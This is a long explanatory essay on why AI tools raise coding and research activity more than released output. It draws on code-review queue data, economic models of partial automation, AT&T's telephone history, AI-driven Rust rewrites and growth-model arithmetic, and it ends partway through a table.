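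Output per developer reached the target only in the tenth month. The tools were not assigned at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on what the industry should expect.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers whose reviewing hours were already more than half full could handle twice as many only by working more hours or spending less time on each change. They mostly seem to have spent less time on each change. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without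 comment roughly doubled. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, and by the end AI reviewers covered most pull requests.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). Careful review apparently grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the rest of the additional pull requests received silent approvals or automated review.

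Waiting times changed as you would expect in a queue. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of cycle time, the time within which nine out of ten merged changes were finished. It rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For changes that got a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sent a smaller share of its work to this slow queue instead of fixing it.

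He and colleagues also found that AI-labeled pull requests took 22 percent longer in total than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They regard this as the bottleneck expected when writing speeds up and reviewing doesn't. But this difference is weaker evidence for a queue than the cycle times are, because changes submitted in the same month mostly wait for the same reviewers, so a longer queue delays both kinds. The difference is more likely due to something about AI-written changes themselves, such as being harder to check.

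The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and after merging an AI-labeled change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But people revert changes that visibly break something, so the revert rate is a poor measure of whether working code will be hard to maintain in two years.

### From code to released software

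After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work into these later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. They also ran the same analysis on tools without AI to check that the method itself did not produce the gains.

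The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three, activity rose by these factors:

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
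| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

A 180 percent increase in commits came with a 30 percent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model fits the data best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. Because they derived this number from the gap, it measures the gap but isn't separate evidence that human work causes it.

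The study measures throughput, so it can't show whether anyone waited longer. A queue at capacity would produce this pattern. The reviewer in the example can raise throughput by at most 25 percent, from 8 items to 10, no matter how many arrive.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has multiplied on Apple's and Chrome's stores, risen more mildly on Google Play and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, which is a large part of the industry.

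### Records from software vendors

Faros and CircleCI, which sell tools to software teams, have published data on their customers' work. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that their customers have a delivery problem, and their data are correlational.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. The median wait for a first review rose by 157 percent. Average time in review tripled, and the median rose by 442 percent. Each developer merged 16 percent more pull requests, and 31 percent more pull requests were merged without any review, human or automated.

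If merges went up by a factor of 1.16 and average time in review by a factor of 3, Little's law implies that about 3.5 times as many pull requests per developer are in review at any moment. This assumes that both figures come from the same teams.

Faros argues that larger and more complex changes can't account for such an increase, and attributes it to poor code that reviewers have to bring up to standard. But a queue could produce it without any decline in quality. In the formula, a reviewer whose load rises from 8 to 9.3 items a week, also a 16 percent increase, takes almost three times as long to return each one. Faros does report more bugs and production failures, so quality may well have fallen, but the review times alone don't show that.

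AI use mostly grew over time, so Faros's comparison is close to a simple before and after, which also picks up everything else that changed over those two years. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same.

CircleCI runs the automated pipelines that build and test code. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version that goes to users. In CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team ran 15 percent more pipelines on feature branches than a year earlier, but 7 percent fewer on the main branch. The top tenth of teams ran almost 50 percent more on feature branches and about the same number on the main branch. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) showed a slight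 improvement, with pipeline runs up 7.7 percent from a year earlier on feature branches and unchanged on the main branch.

Bowley's critique of these figures, *More code, less delivery*, points out that a pipeline run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. A team that merges fewer but larger changes would have fewer pipeline runs on the main branch without delivering less. CircleCI's figures support the claim that the extra coding has not led to a matching increase in merges, but they don't show that teams deliver less than before.

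Jellyfish, another vendor, reported a smaller example from its own developers. Those who used an AI review tool shipped roughly twice as many pull requests as those who didn't, but their median cycle time was 17.8 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for non-users. Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers. The users may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but if the explanation is right, AI raised throughput and lengthened cycle time in the same team.

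Evidence from outside the vendors suggests that the problem of unreviewed code is milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests throughout the period. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests written by a human with AI closed faster than others, and that most closed without an explicit review, which removes the wait for one.

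### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

Scientists report a buildup like the one in code review, with hypotheses waiting for experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. They reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

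Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. These figures are self-reported, and the respondents came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

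A growing backlog probably does less harm in a laboratory than in code review, because a laboratory doesn't have to test every idea. Suppose the value of an idea is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a lab can test only one. On average, an idea picked at random is worth 50, while the best of ten is worth about 91. If researchers can tell which ideas are best, having more ideas to choose from makes each experiment more valuable, even though the number of experiments stays the same.

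It is uncertain whether they can tell. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI mainly adds safe ideas, the best of ten ideas may not be much better than the best of two.

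Fields also differ in how soon they reach this limit. A computer scientist can often test an idea on the same machine that produced it, although large simulations still need computing time. When an AI model predicts a protein's function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it, so checking the prediction means running the experiment.

### Other reasons for the gap between code and releases

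A gap between activity and releases could mean that much of the extra code has little value, not that work is stuck in a queue. The app store figures fit this explanation well, since the share of new apps that fail to find even a modest audience has risen. The 17-fold increase in lines of code also fits, because it must include a lot of wordy or throwaway code if commits rose only 2.8-fold. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, bug fixes and new features grew fastest, and routine maintenance grew more slowly. That counts against the idea that developers padded their output to meet the target, although a title such as "fix" or "feature" doesn't show how much a change was worth. If low value is the main explanation, hiring more reviewers would only help companies release more software that few people want.

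Larger units of work could also explain part of the gap. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61, and Faros found that average size rose by 51 percent. A team that publishes a release on the first of every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles what goes into each one, so a count of releases wouldn't show the improvement. Larger changes also take longer to review, which reduces review capacity, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on the queue.

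Finally, the results may not have appeared yet. A project started with an AI agent in early 2026 may not have reached its first release, and an app can take longer than three months to find users. But delay doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because then the gap should be small for older tools. Demirer and colleagues found the same gap for autocomplete, which has been widely available since 2022. It raised commits by 36 percent but releases by only 10 percent.

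Waiting times are the best way to tell these explanations apart. Scheduled releases and worthless code that nobody submits for review would each create a gap between activity and output without making anyone wait longer. Faros found longer waits, as did He and colleagues, so congestion probably explains part of the gap in companies. Low demand could explain more of the gap in the public projects and app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied.

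### Limiting intake and adding capacity

A manager can change two numbers in the formula, arrivals and capacity. Managers usually control arrivals by capping unfinished work. Suppose 12 items a week are ready for the reviewer, who refuses to have more than five on hand at once. Under the same assumptions as before, an accepted item takes about a third of a week, and the reviewer still completes nine a week. The cap leaves about a tenth of the reviewer's capacity unused, because the desk is sometimes empty, and turns away one item in four.

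The cap helps if authors drop their weakest ideas, test their work more thoroughly before they submit it, or stop writing for a while and help with reviews. If they instead keep the items over the cap in a folder and try again the next week, the items wait just as long, but nobody measures the wait.

Adding capacity has a large effect when arrivals are close to capacity. With 9.5 arrivals a week, raising capacity by 20 percent, from 10 to 12 a week, cuts the average time by 80 percent, from two weeks to 0.4. Capacity can also grow by a smaller percentage than arrivals without lengthening the average time. To keep the average at half a week, capacity has to exceed arrivals by two a week, so if arrivals double from 8 to 16, capacity has to rise from 10 to 18.

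Teams can increase review capacity by adding reviewers, who need time to learn the code, or by making each item easier to review. Faros recommends limits on the size of changes and automatic tests that an AI agent has to pass before a person sees its work. Reducing failures also frees capacity. Between CircleCI's two reports, the share of main-branch runs that succeeded rose from 70.8 to 76.7 percent. If teams repeat each failed run until it passes, the average number of runs per successful change falls from 1.41 to 1.30.

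AI reviewers can add capacity too, if an organization trusts them to approve work, but so far they don't seem to have solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties that come with more code. The study is correlational, and its interviews suggest that teams with too much to review may be more likely to adopt AI review.

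The largest source of extra capacity for the later steps is the people whose own work AI has sped up. Suppose a developer can write two changes in a week of writing or review eight in a week of reviewing. A team that spends 20 percent of its time on reviews can review everything it writes, and it completes 1.6 changes per developer per week. If AI makes writing ten times faster and the team keeps the same split, each developer writes 16 changes a week but reviews only 1.6, so the backlog grows by more than 14 changes per developer each week. If the team instead spends 71 percent of its time on reviews, it completes 5.7 changes per developer per week, 3.6 times as many as before.

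Amdahl's formula predicts this gain when 80 percent of the work becomes ten times faster, so the team gets it only if most of its work becomes reviewing. The team would also have to write slightly less than it can review, to leave some spare capacity. Many developers may not want such a job, and Faros reports that the hardest reviews fall on senior engineers, who are the scarcest.

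## Why can automating part of a job gain little until the rest is automated too?

Amdahl's formula treats the steps of a job as separate, so automating one step saves the hours it used to take and leaves the other steps unchanged. A team that moves its developers from writing code to reviewing it gets the predicted gain only if reviewing takes no longer once AI does the writing. Several economists have recently modeled jobs that don't work this way. A mistake in one task can spoil the results of others, doing one task can teach a worker something she needs for another, and a task can be so closely tied to a firm's equipment and routines that a machine can't take it over until the firm changes those too.

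### Tasks whose quality multiplies

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer took the name for a theory of production that he published in 1993. It covers products that take many steps, each of which has to go well for the result to be worth much. In such work, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, quality multiplies across the steps:

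output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the product's value that survives one step. If a report takes ten steps and each preserves 99 percent of the value, the finished report has 90 percent of its possible value. At 95 percent per step it has 60 percent, and at 90 percent it has 35 percent. A worker who cuts the loss at every step from 10 percent to 5 percent therefore produces 72 percent more value.

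The value of improving one step depends on how good the others are. Raising a single step from 90 to 99 percent adds 8 percentage points to the report's value if the other nine steps are at 99 percent, but only 3.5 points if they are at 90. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concluded that automating some steps well makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

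Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of one job. The worker has h hours for n tasks. The quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it multiplied by a, a measure of skill, so in this version quality can rise above 1. The best plan is to spend h/n hours on every task, which gives an output of (a·h/n)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does any one task at a fixed quality θ (theta). If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the others:

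output = θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

A machine that does a task worse than the worker did can still raise output, because the worker then does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In a job with five tasks, automating one raises output as long as the machine reaches 41 percent of the worker's original quality on that task.

Suppose the worker has five hours for five tasks and produces $100 of output a day. Machines work as well as she did before automation, and each costs $170 a day, including integration with the firm's other systems.

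| Tasks automated | Worker's hours per remaining task | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 1.25 | $244 | $74 |
| 2 | 1.67 | $463 | $123 |
| 3 | 2.5 | $625 | $115 |
| 4 | 5 | $500 | −$180 |

Automating one task adds $144 and costs $170, so it loses money. Automating two adds $363 and costs $340, so it makes money. A manager who tries one machine, sees the loss and gives up will miss the gain from using two. Adoption can also be sudden even when machines improve gradually. At $170 per machine, the firm automates nothing until machines reach 97.5 percent of the worker's original quality, then automates two tasks together. But if each machine cost $100, automating a single task would be profitable on its own.

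Labor income can rise in this model. With two machines, the worker brings in $123 after the firm pays for them, compared with $100 before, so a firm competing for workers could pay her more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that her pay becomes harder to predict once the firm can credibly threaten to automate everything. The number of jobs also depends on whether customers buy more when the product gets better or cheaper.

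It is unclear how easily a machine can take over the last task. A worker with one task left spends all five hours on it, so a machine has to beat work that gets five times as much attention as before. But automating that task saves the firm her entire wage. Imas points out that a company has much more reason to spend $10 million automating the only task left in a job than automating one of 20. A reader of Imas's article concluded that such jobs would become steadily more valuable and then disappear overnight.

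All these results depend on the model's weakest assumption, that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents may well think harder about strategy, but someone with five hours to check a one-hour invoice won't check it five times as well. The worker can finish early or take on more invoices when extra time adds nothing, as in Amdahl's formula. If the extra time does improve the work, it goes into quality, so a time study would find no change in cycle time or throughput.

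*Automation Enables Specialization*, a study of supermarket cashiers, gives some evidence that people do better when they have fewer tasks. Cashiers rotated between the usual job and one in which they only scanned purchases and didn't collect payment. They scanned more than 10 percent faster in the narrower job. The gain was in speed rather than quality and was far smaller than the gains in the table.

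### Tasks that teach the worker something

A cashier probably learns little about scanning from collecting payment. In other jobs, a worker who hands one task to AI gets worse at the next. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. If an AI system takes over the writing, and debugging takes her twice as long because she didn't write the code, she saves no time.

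In an eight-hour day with four hours of each, the result depends on how productive she is at debugging unfamiliar code:

| Productivity at debugging AI's code, relative to her own | Hours of debugging | Hours saved | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Amdahl's formula gives the top row. Someone who measured only the time spent writing code would report an enormous improvement in every row.

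Now suppose that AI learns to debug as well. In the bottom row, where automating the writing saved nothing, this saves all eight hours. The order matters in this example. If AI had learned to debug first, it would have saved four hours right away, because the programmer would still write her own code as quickly as before.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* generalizes the example. Employers usually hire people for jobs rather than single tasks, and the paper suggests this may be because performing one task makes a worker better at related ones. It calls a cluster of tasks with strong effects of this kind a "workflow". When machines can do only the first few tasks in a workflow, output rises little or not at all, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Once machines can do the rest too, nobody needs the practice and the firm can use the machines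 fully.

This theory also explains why a company might have capable AI tools but barely use them. An analyst may insist on cleaning her own data because she notices errors while doing it, or just because she is used to working that way, and an outsider can't easily tell which. One test is whether colleagues who delegate the cleaning later produce worse analyses.

The practice that workers get from a task may matter years later. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers gain skill from the tasks they perform and some later become managers. If a law firm automates its junior lawyers' work, for example, the savings appear in the first year but any shortage of experienced lawyers appears much later, so a short trial of the tool would show only the savings.

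*Workflows and Automation* also predicts that larger-scale automation raises output even more if machines learn from experience across a wider range of tasks than any one person can do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests a limit to this effect. In its simulations, letting machines learn from data on other tasks gives automation a one-time boost but does not change its long-run pace.

Automating part of a job can make a worker better or worse at the rest. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers do the remaining tasks better because they have more time to focus on them, while in Trammell's, they do them more slowly or less well because they lose practice. Both effects can occur in the same job. A doctor who no longer takes notes has more attention for the patient, but may remember less of the conversation. The total gain depends on which effect is larger, which can't be determined from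 a list of the tasks AI can do.

### A task that touches everything else

In the telephone's first decades, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

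Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why automating telephone switching took nearly 90 years. AT&T had plenty of money, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switches closely. It also had a strong motive, since operators made up over half of its workforce and cities were running short of qualified operators.

The difficulty was that AT&T had built its whole business around operators. They also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped callers who had the wrong number. To do without them, the company had to change much more than the switchboard:

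- Customers needed telephones with dials, new numbers and new directories. AT&T taught them to dial through newspapers, radio, films and demonstrations, and some were annoyed at having to do the operator's work.
- In large cities, callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number. A dial with only digits couldn't handle names, so the company put letters next to the digits.
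- Local offices had to rewire or move to new buildings, find other ways to provide information and emergency services, and keep temporary operators until the changeover.
- Machines replaced wages with capital costs, which changed the company's accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

Census records show that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch to dialing cut the number of operators by nearly half. The numbers of clerks and mechanics grew, partly because they took over work operators used to do. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 percent.

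In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a firm might not save money by automating only its central task. Each of the firm's activities combines its own task with the central one, such as connecting calls, which they all share. Automating a task lowers costs, but so does using the same method, manual or mechanical, for tasks that have to fit together. Suppose an activity would cost $100, minus $15 for each task a machine does and another $20 if both tasks use the same method. It costs $80 when people do both tasks. Automating only the central task raises the cost to $85, because the firm saves $15 but loses the $20 saving from using one method. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to $50.

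Dialing spread slowly even after AT&T had learned how to introduce it. It reached 32 percent of the Bell System, AT&T's network, by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Large cities went first because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. Q customers form Q(Q − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about half a million for 1,000 customers and five billion for 100,000. Operators in a big city therefore had more exchanges to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, and each new customer made the problem worse. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dialing, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7 percent of smaller ones.

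The full 90 years overstate how much interdependence within an organization delays automation. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found that the machines saved little and gave no better service, and the company needed about another decade to make them as fast and accurate as operators. The small savings available in small towns explain much of the delay after 1919. This should delay AI less, because a software company can copy a program at almost no cost, while AT&T had to equip every exchange. But each customer still has to change its own routines.

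Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay. AT&T was a monopoly whose profits the government limited, but the rules rewarded investment in equipment. Britain and Australia, which had state-run telephone services, took 64 and 79 years to get from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

Other inventions spread quickly because they replaced one task and left the rest alone. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without reorganizing the farm, and a washing machine did the laundry without changing how a family cooked. An AI system that flags suspicious card payments likewise requires little change to other work, but one that takes over coordinating a hospital ward would, like the telephone switch, require changing the work around it.

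### Small gains, then large ones

Each of these models allows a long period of small gains followed by a rapid change, but they differ in what changes. In Trammell's model, output rises sharply once AI can do the rest of a workflow. In Gans and Goldfarb's, the firm suddenly automates several tasks, although automating the first one might already have improved its product. At AT&T, partial automation could have raised costs that full automation would lower.

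Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup that grows as AI covers more of the work, but in the formula, automating a step saves the hours that step takes, whether AI takes it over first or last. With four hours of coding and four of debugging, it predicts that automating each will save four hours. In Trammell's example, automating the first step saves nothing, and automating the second saves all eight hours. A ceiling calculated from the hours people spend on each task today can therefore be too high at first, and it doesn't account for a larger gain later.

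Amdahl's arithmetic works well where a task is separate from the rest. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over soldering in the production of electric motors and raised the output of that stage by an estimated 81 to 99 percent. The stage accounted for only about a tenth of the 3,197 seconds that each motor took, so the estimated gain for the whole factory process was about 5 percent. Soldering by hand had taken only 163 of those seconds, so even a robot that soldered instantly could not have raised the gain above about 5.4 percent.

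Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain how better AI can lead to slow progress at first and fast progress later, even without learning effects. A person has to check AI's work, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person needs to check only the last result. The whole chain then takes one check, however long it is. A longer chain saves more checks but is more likely to contain an error.

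Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour. AI does a step almost instantly, but a person then needs 40 minutes to check the result, whether AI did one step or several in a row. If the person finds an error, AI redoes those steps and the person checks them again.

| AI's success rate per step | Arrangement with the least human time | Average human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Five steps by hand | 300 minutes |
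| 60% | Two chains of two steps, one step by hand | 282 minutes |
| 70% | One chain of two steps, one of three | 198 minutes |
| 80% | One chain of five steps | 122 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of five steps | 68 minutes |

Improving from 50 to 60 percent saves 18 minutes, and improving from 60 to 70 percent saves 84. Human time starts to fall faster at the point where the best arrangement changes, but it doesn't drop suddenly, because the old and new arrangements take equally long there. The way people work does change suddenly, since someone who did a step by hand last month now only checks the result at the end of a chain of steps.

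The position of a human step also matters. Suppose the success rate is 90 percent and a person still has to do the third of the five steps. This splits the chain in two and raises human time from 68 minutes to 159. Of the 91 added minutes, 60 are for the step itself and 31 are for extra checking. If the human step were the fifth instead, the total would be 121 minutes. Two jobs in which AI can do four out of five steps may therefore gain quite different amounts.

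Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in records of how people use Anthropic's models. AI does consecutive steps of a workflow far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps occur in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the step in a workflow where it also does the neighboring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps for occupations, but the pattern also appears in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These results fit the theory, but the data cover where people use AI and don't measure how much time chaining saves.

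*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents another model, in which tasks usually move between jobs gradually as technology improves, but abruptly when the number of jobs changes or firms adopt standard interfaces.

These models make a disappointing AI project harder to interpret. Small gains could mean that the firm is near a permanent ceiling or that it has automated only the first part of a workflow. Anyone can excuse a failed project by promising later benefits, so the promise needs support. It is more believable if AI is already close to doing the remaining tasks, and if people can name what still forces them to do the automatable ones by hand.

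### Two programs that AI rewrote

In 2026 engineers used AI for almost every step of some very large rewrites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised Anthropic's Claude models and finished in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that was not yet public. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post that quotes him, the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, and a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand.

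According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, dozens of AI agents working in parallel translated Bun's code into Rust in about two days. Each set of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults before the agents saved it. The translated code still didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

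*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the project would once have taken a whole team one or two years.

If those estimates are right, Bun's rewrite was about 33 times faster than a manual one, and GitHub's was three to seven times faster. Both figures compare the actual duration with an engineer's guess at how long a manual rewrite would have taken. Both are still far larger than the gains in releases that studies of ordinary software development have found.

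A rewrite suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers don't have to stop to ask customers or managers what they want. Bun also had an extensive set of tests. Willison (2026) notes that these were in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the old and the new version. This let agents find many of their own mistakes and try again without waiting for a person.

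Automatic tests are especially valuable when work succeeds only if every step is right. If AI does each of ten steps correctly 95 percent of the time, all ten are right only 60 percent of the time. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and AI repeats the failed steps until they pass, the chance that all ten are right rises to about 95 percent.

A rewrite also avoids most of the trouble AT&T had with its telephones. The new Bun was meant to do what the old one did, so users didn't have to learn a new way of working. It was widely used within weeks of the merge. In July, Willison found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices.

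But tests cover only what someone thought to test. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the new version passed 99.8 percent of Bun's existing tests when Sumner merged it in May. Other programmers then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. Sumner had wanted the rewrite partly because he worried about crashes, and those sections can still contain the kind of error that causes them. Some unsafe code is normal in a program that works so closely with the computer's memory, so the blocks don't make the port a failure, but passing the tests didn't show how safe it was.

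The rewrites also leave out much of what slows down a new product. An analysis that Willison quotes lists deciding and specifying what to build among the real bottlenecks in software work. Bun's developers had already settled what to build in the old version, through years of choices and user complaints. A company building something new has no finished program to copy and no complete set of tests, and it may learn what customers want only after they have tried a version.

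An 11-day measurement also can't include the time spent on later maintenance. Bun's engineers now maintain more than a million lines of Rust that AI wrote. If they are as slow with unfamiliar code as the programmer in Trammell's example, fixing bugs will take them longer than before, unless AI does most of that work too.

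## How much do the remaining human tasks hold back output in growth models?

Whole economies, like companies, can gain little from automating only part of their work. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, its average since 1870. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of an essay by the economist Charles Jones, attributes this to the tasks computers couldn't do, which limited the economy's gains from the tasks they could. Growth models estimate the size of this effect, and the estimates depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

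### The production function

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy or a firm gets from what goes into it. Economists who model automation often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is total output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that get done.
- The weights α₁ to αₙ (alpha) add up to 1 and reflect how important each task is.
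- ρ (rho) is σ in a form that suits the formula. For example, σ = 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and σ = 2 gives ρ = 0.5.
- The outer power, 1/ρ, converts the sum back into units of output, so that doubling every task doubles output.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power turns large numbers into small ones. A task the economy does in abundance then adds almost nothing to the sum, so the scarcest tasks largely determine output.

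Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, and one unit of each gives one unit of output. If the first task increases and the second stays the same, output becomes:

| σ | Output if the first task increases tenfold | Output if the first task increases without limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

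The row for σ = 0.5 has the same numbers as Amdahl's formula for a job in which steps that took half of the time are sped up, even though Amdahl's law is a case of σ = 0. They match because the second task in the table keeps only the resources it had before, while in Amdahl's law whoever finishes the first step early moves straight on to the second. Whether resources can move between tasks matters about as much as σ does.

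### From bottlenecks to weak links

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI as a continuation of earlier automation. In the model, machines take over more tasks over time at an assumed pace, and neither machines nor people get better at the tasks they do. The economists argued that the tasks left to people, which they called bottlenecks, could keep growth moderate even with a lot of automation, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

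Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extended this model and fitted it to US data. In their version, machines improve at different rates for different tasks, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than people can. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a tractor can replace everyone who tills a field by hand. Across tasks, σ is below 1, so no amount of tilling makes up for a missing harvest.

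They call the essential tasks "weak links" rather than bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of research, where computers can invert matrices very fast but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Suppose AI could do some of the economy's tasks infinitely well. Let s be the share of total income that those tasks earn today. In a competitive economy, this also equals their share of the sum inside the brackets of the production function. With σ below 1, the gain follows in three steps:

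1. As the output of the perfected tasks grows without limit, their terms in the sum shrink to zero, because ρ is negative.
2. The sum falls to 1 − s times its old value.
3. Raising the sum to the power 1/ρ, which equals −σ/(1 − σ), turns this fall into a rise in output.

New output divided by old output is therefore:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, the gain is 0.9 percent. They then consider all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for such work, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3 they put the gain at 18 percent. (The formula gives 1.19, so 19 percent would be closer.)

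That is a tiny gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy, and it depends on the assumption that the remaining tasks get no extra resources. Under that assumption, everyone whose work AI took over contributes nothing afterwards, even though hospitals and building sites could use more people.

Now suppose that the freed resources spread evenly over the remaining tasks. Those tasks used to get 1 − s of all resources and now get everything, so each gets 1/(1 − s) times as much as before. Output rises by that factor on top of the first gain, which adds 1 to the exponent:

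gain = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

| σ | Software (s = 2%), nothing moves | Software, freed resources move | Cognitive work (s = 1/3), nothing moves | Cognitive work, freed resources move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
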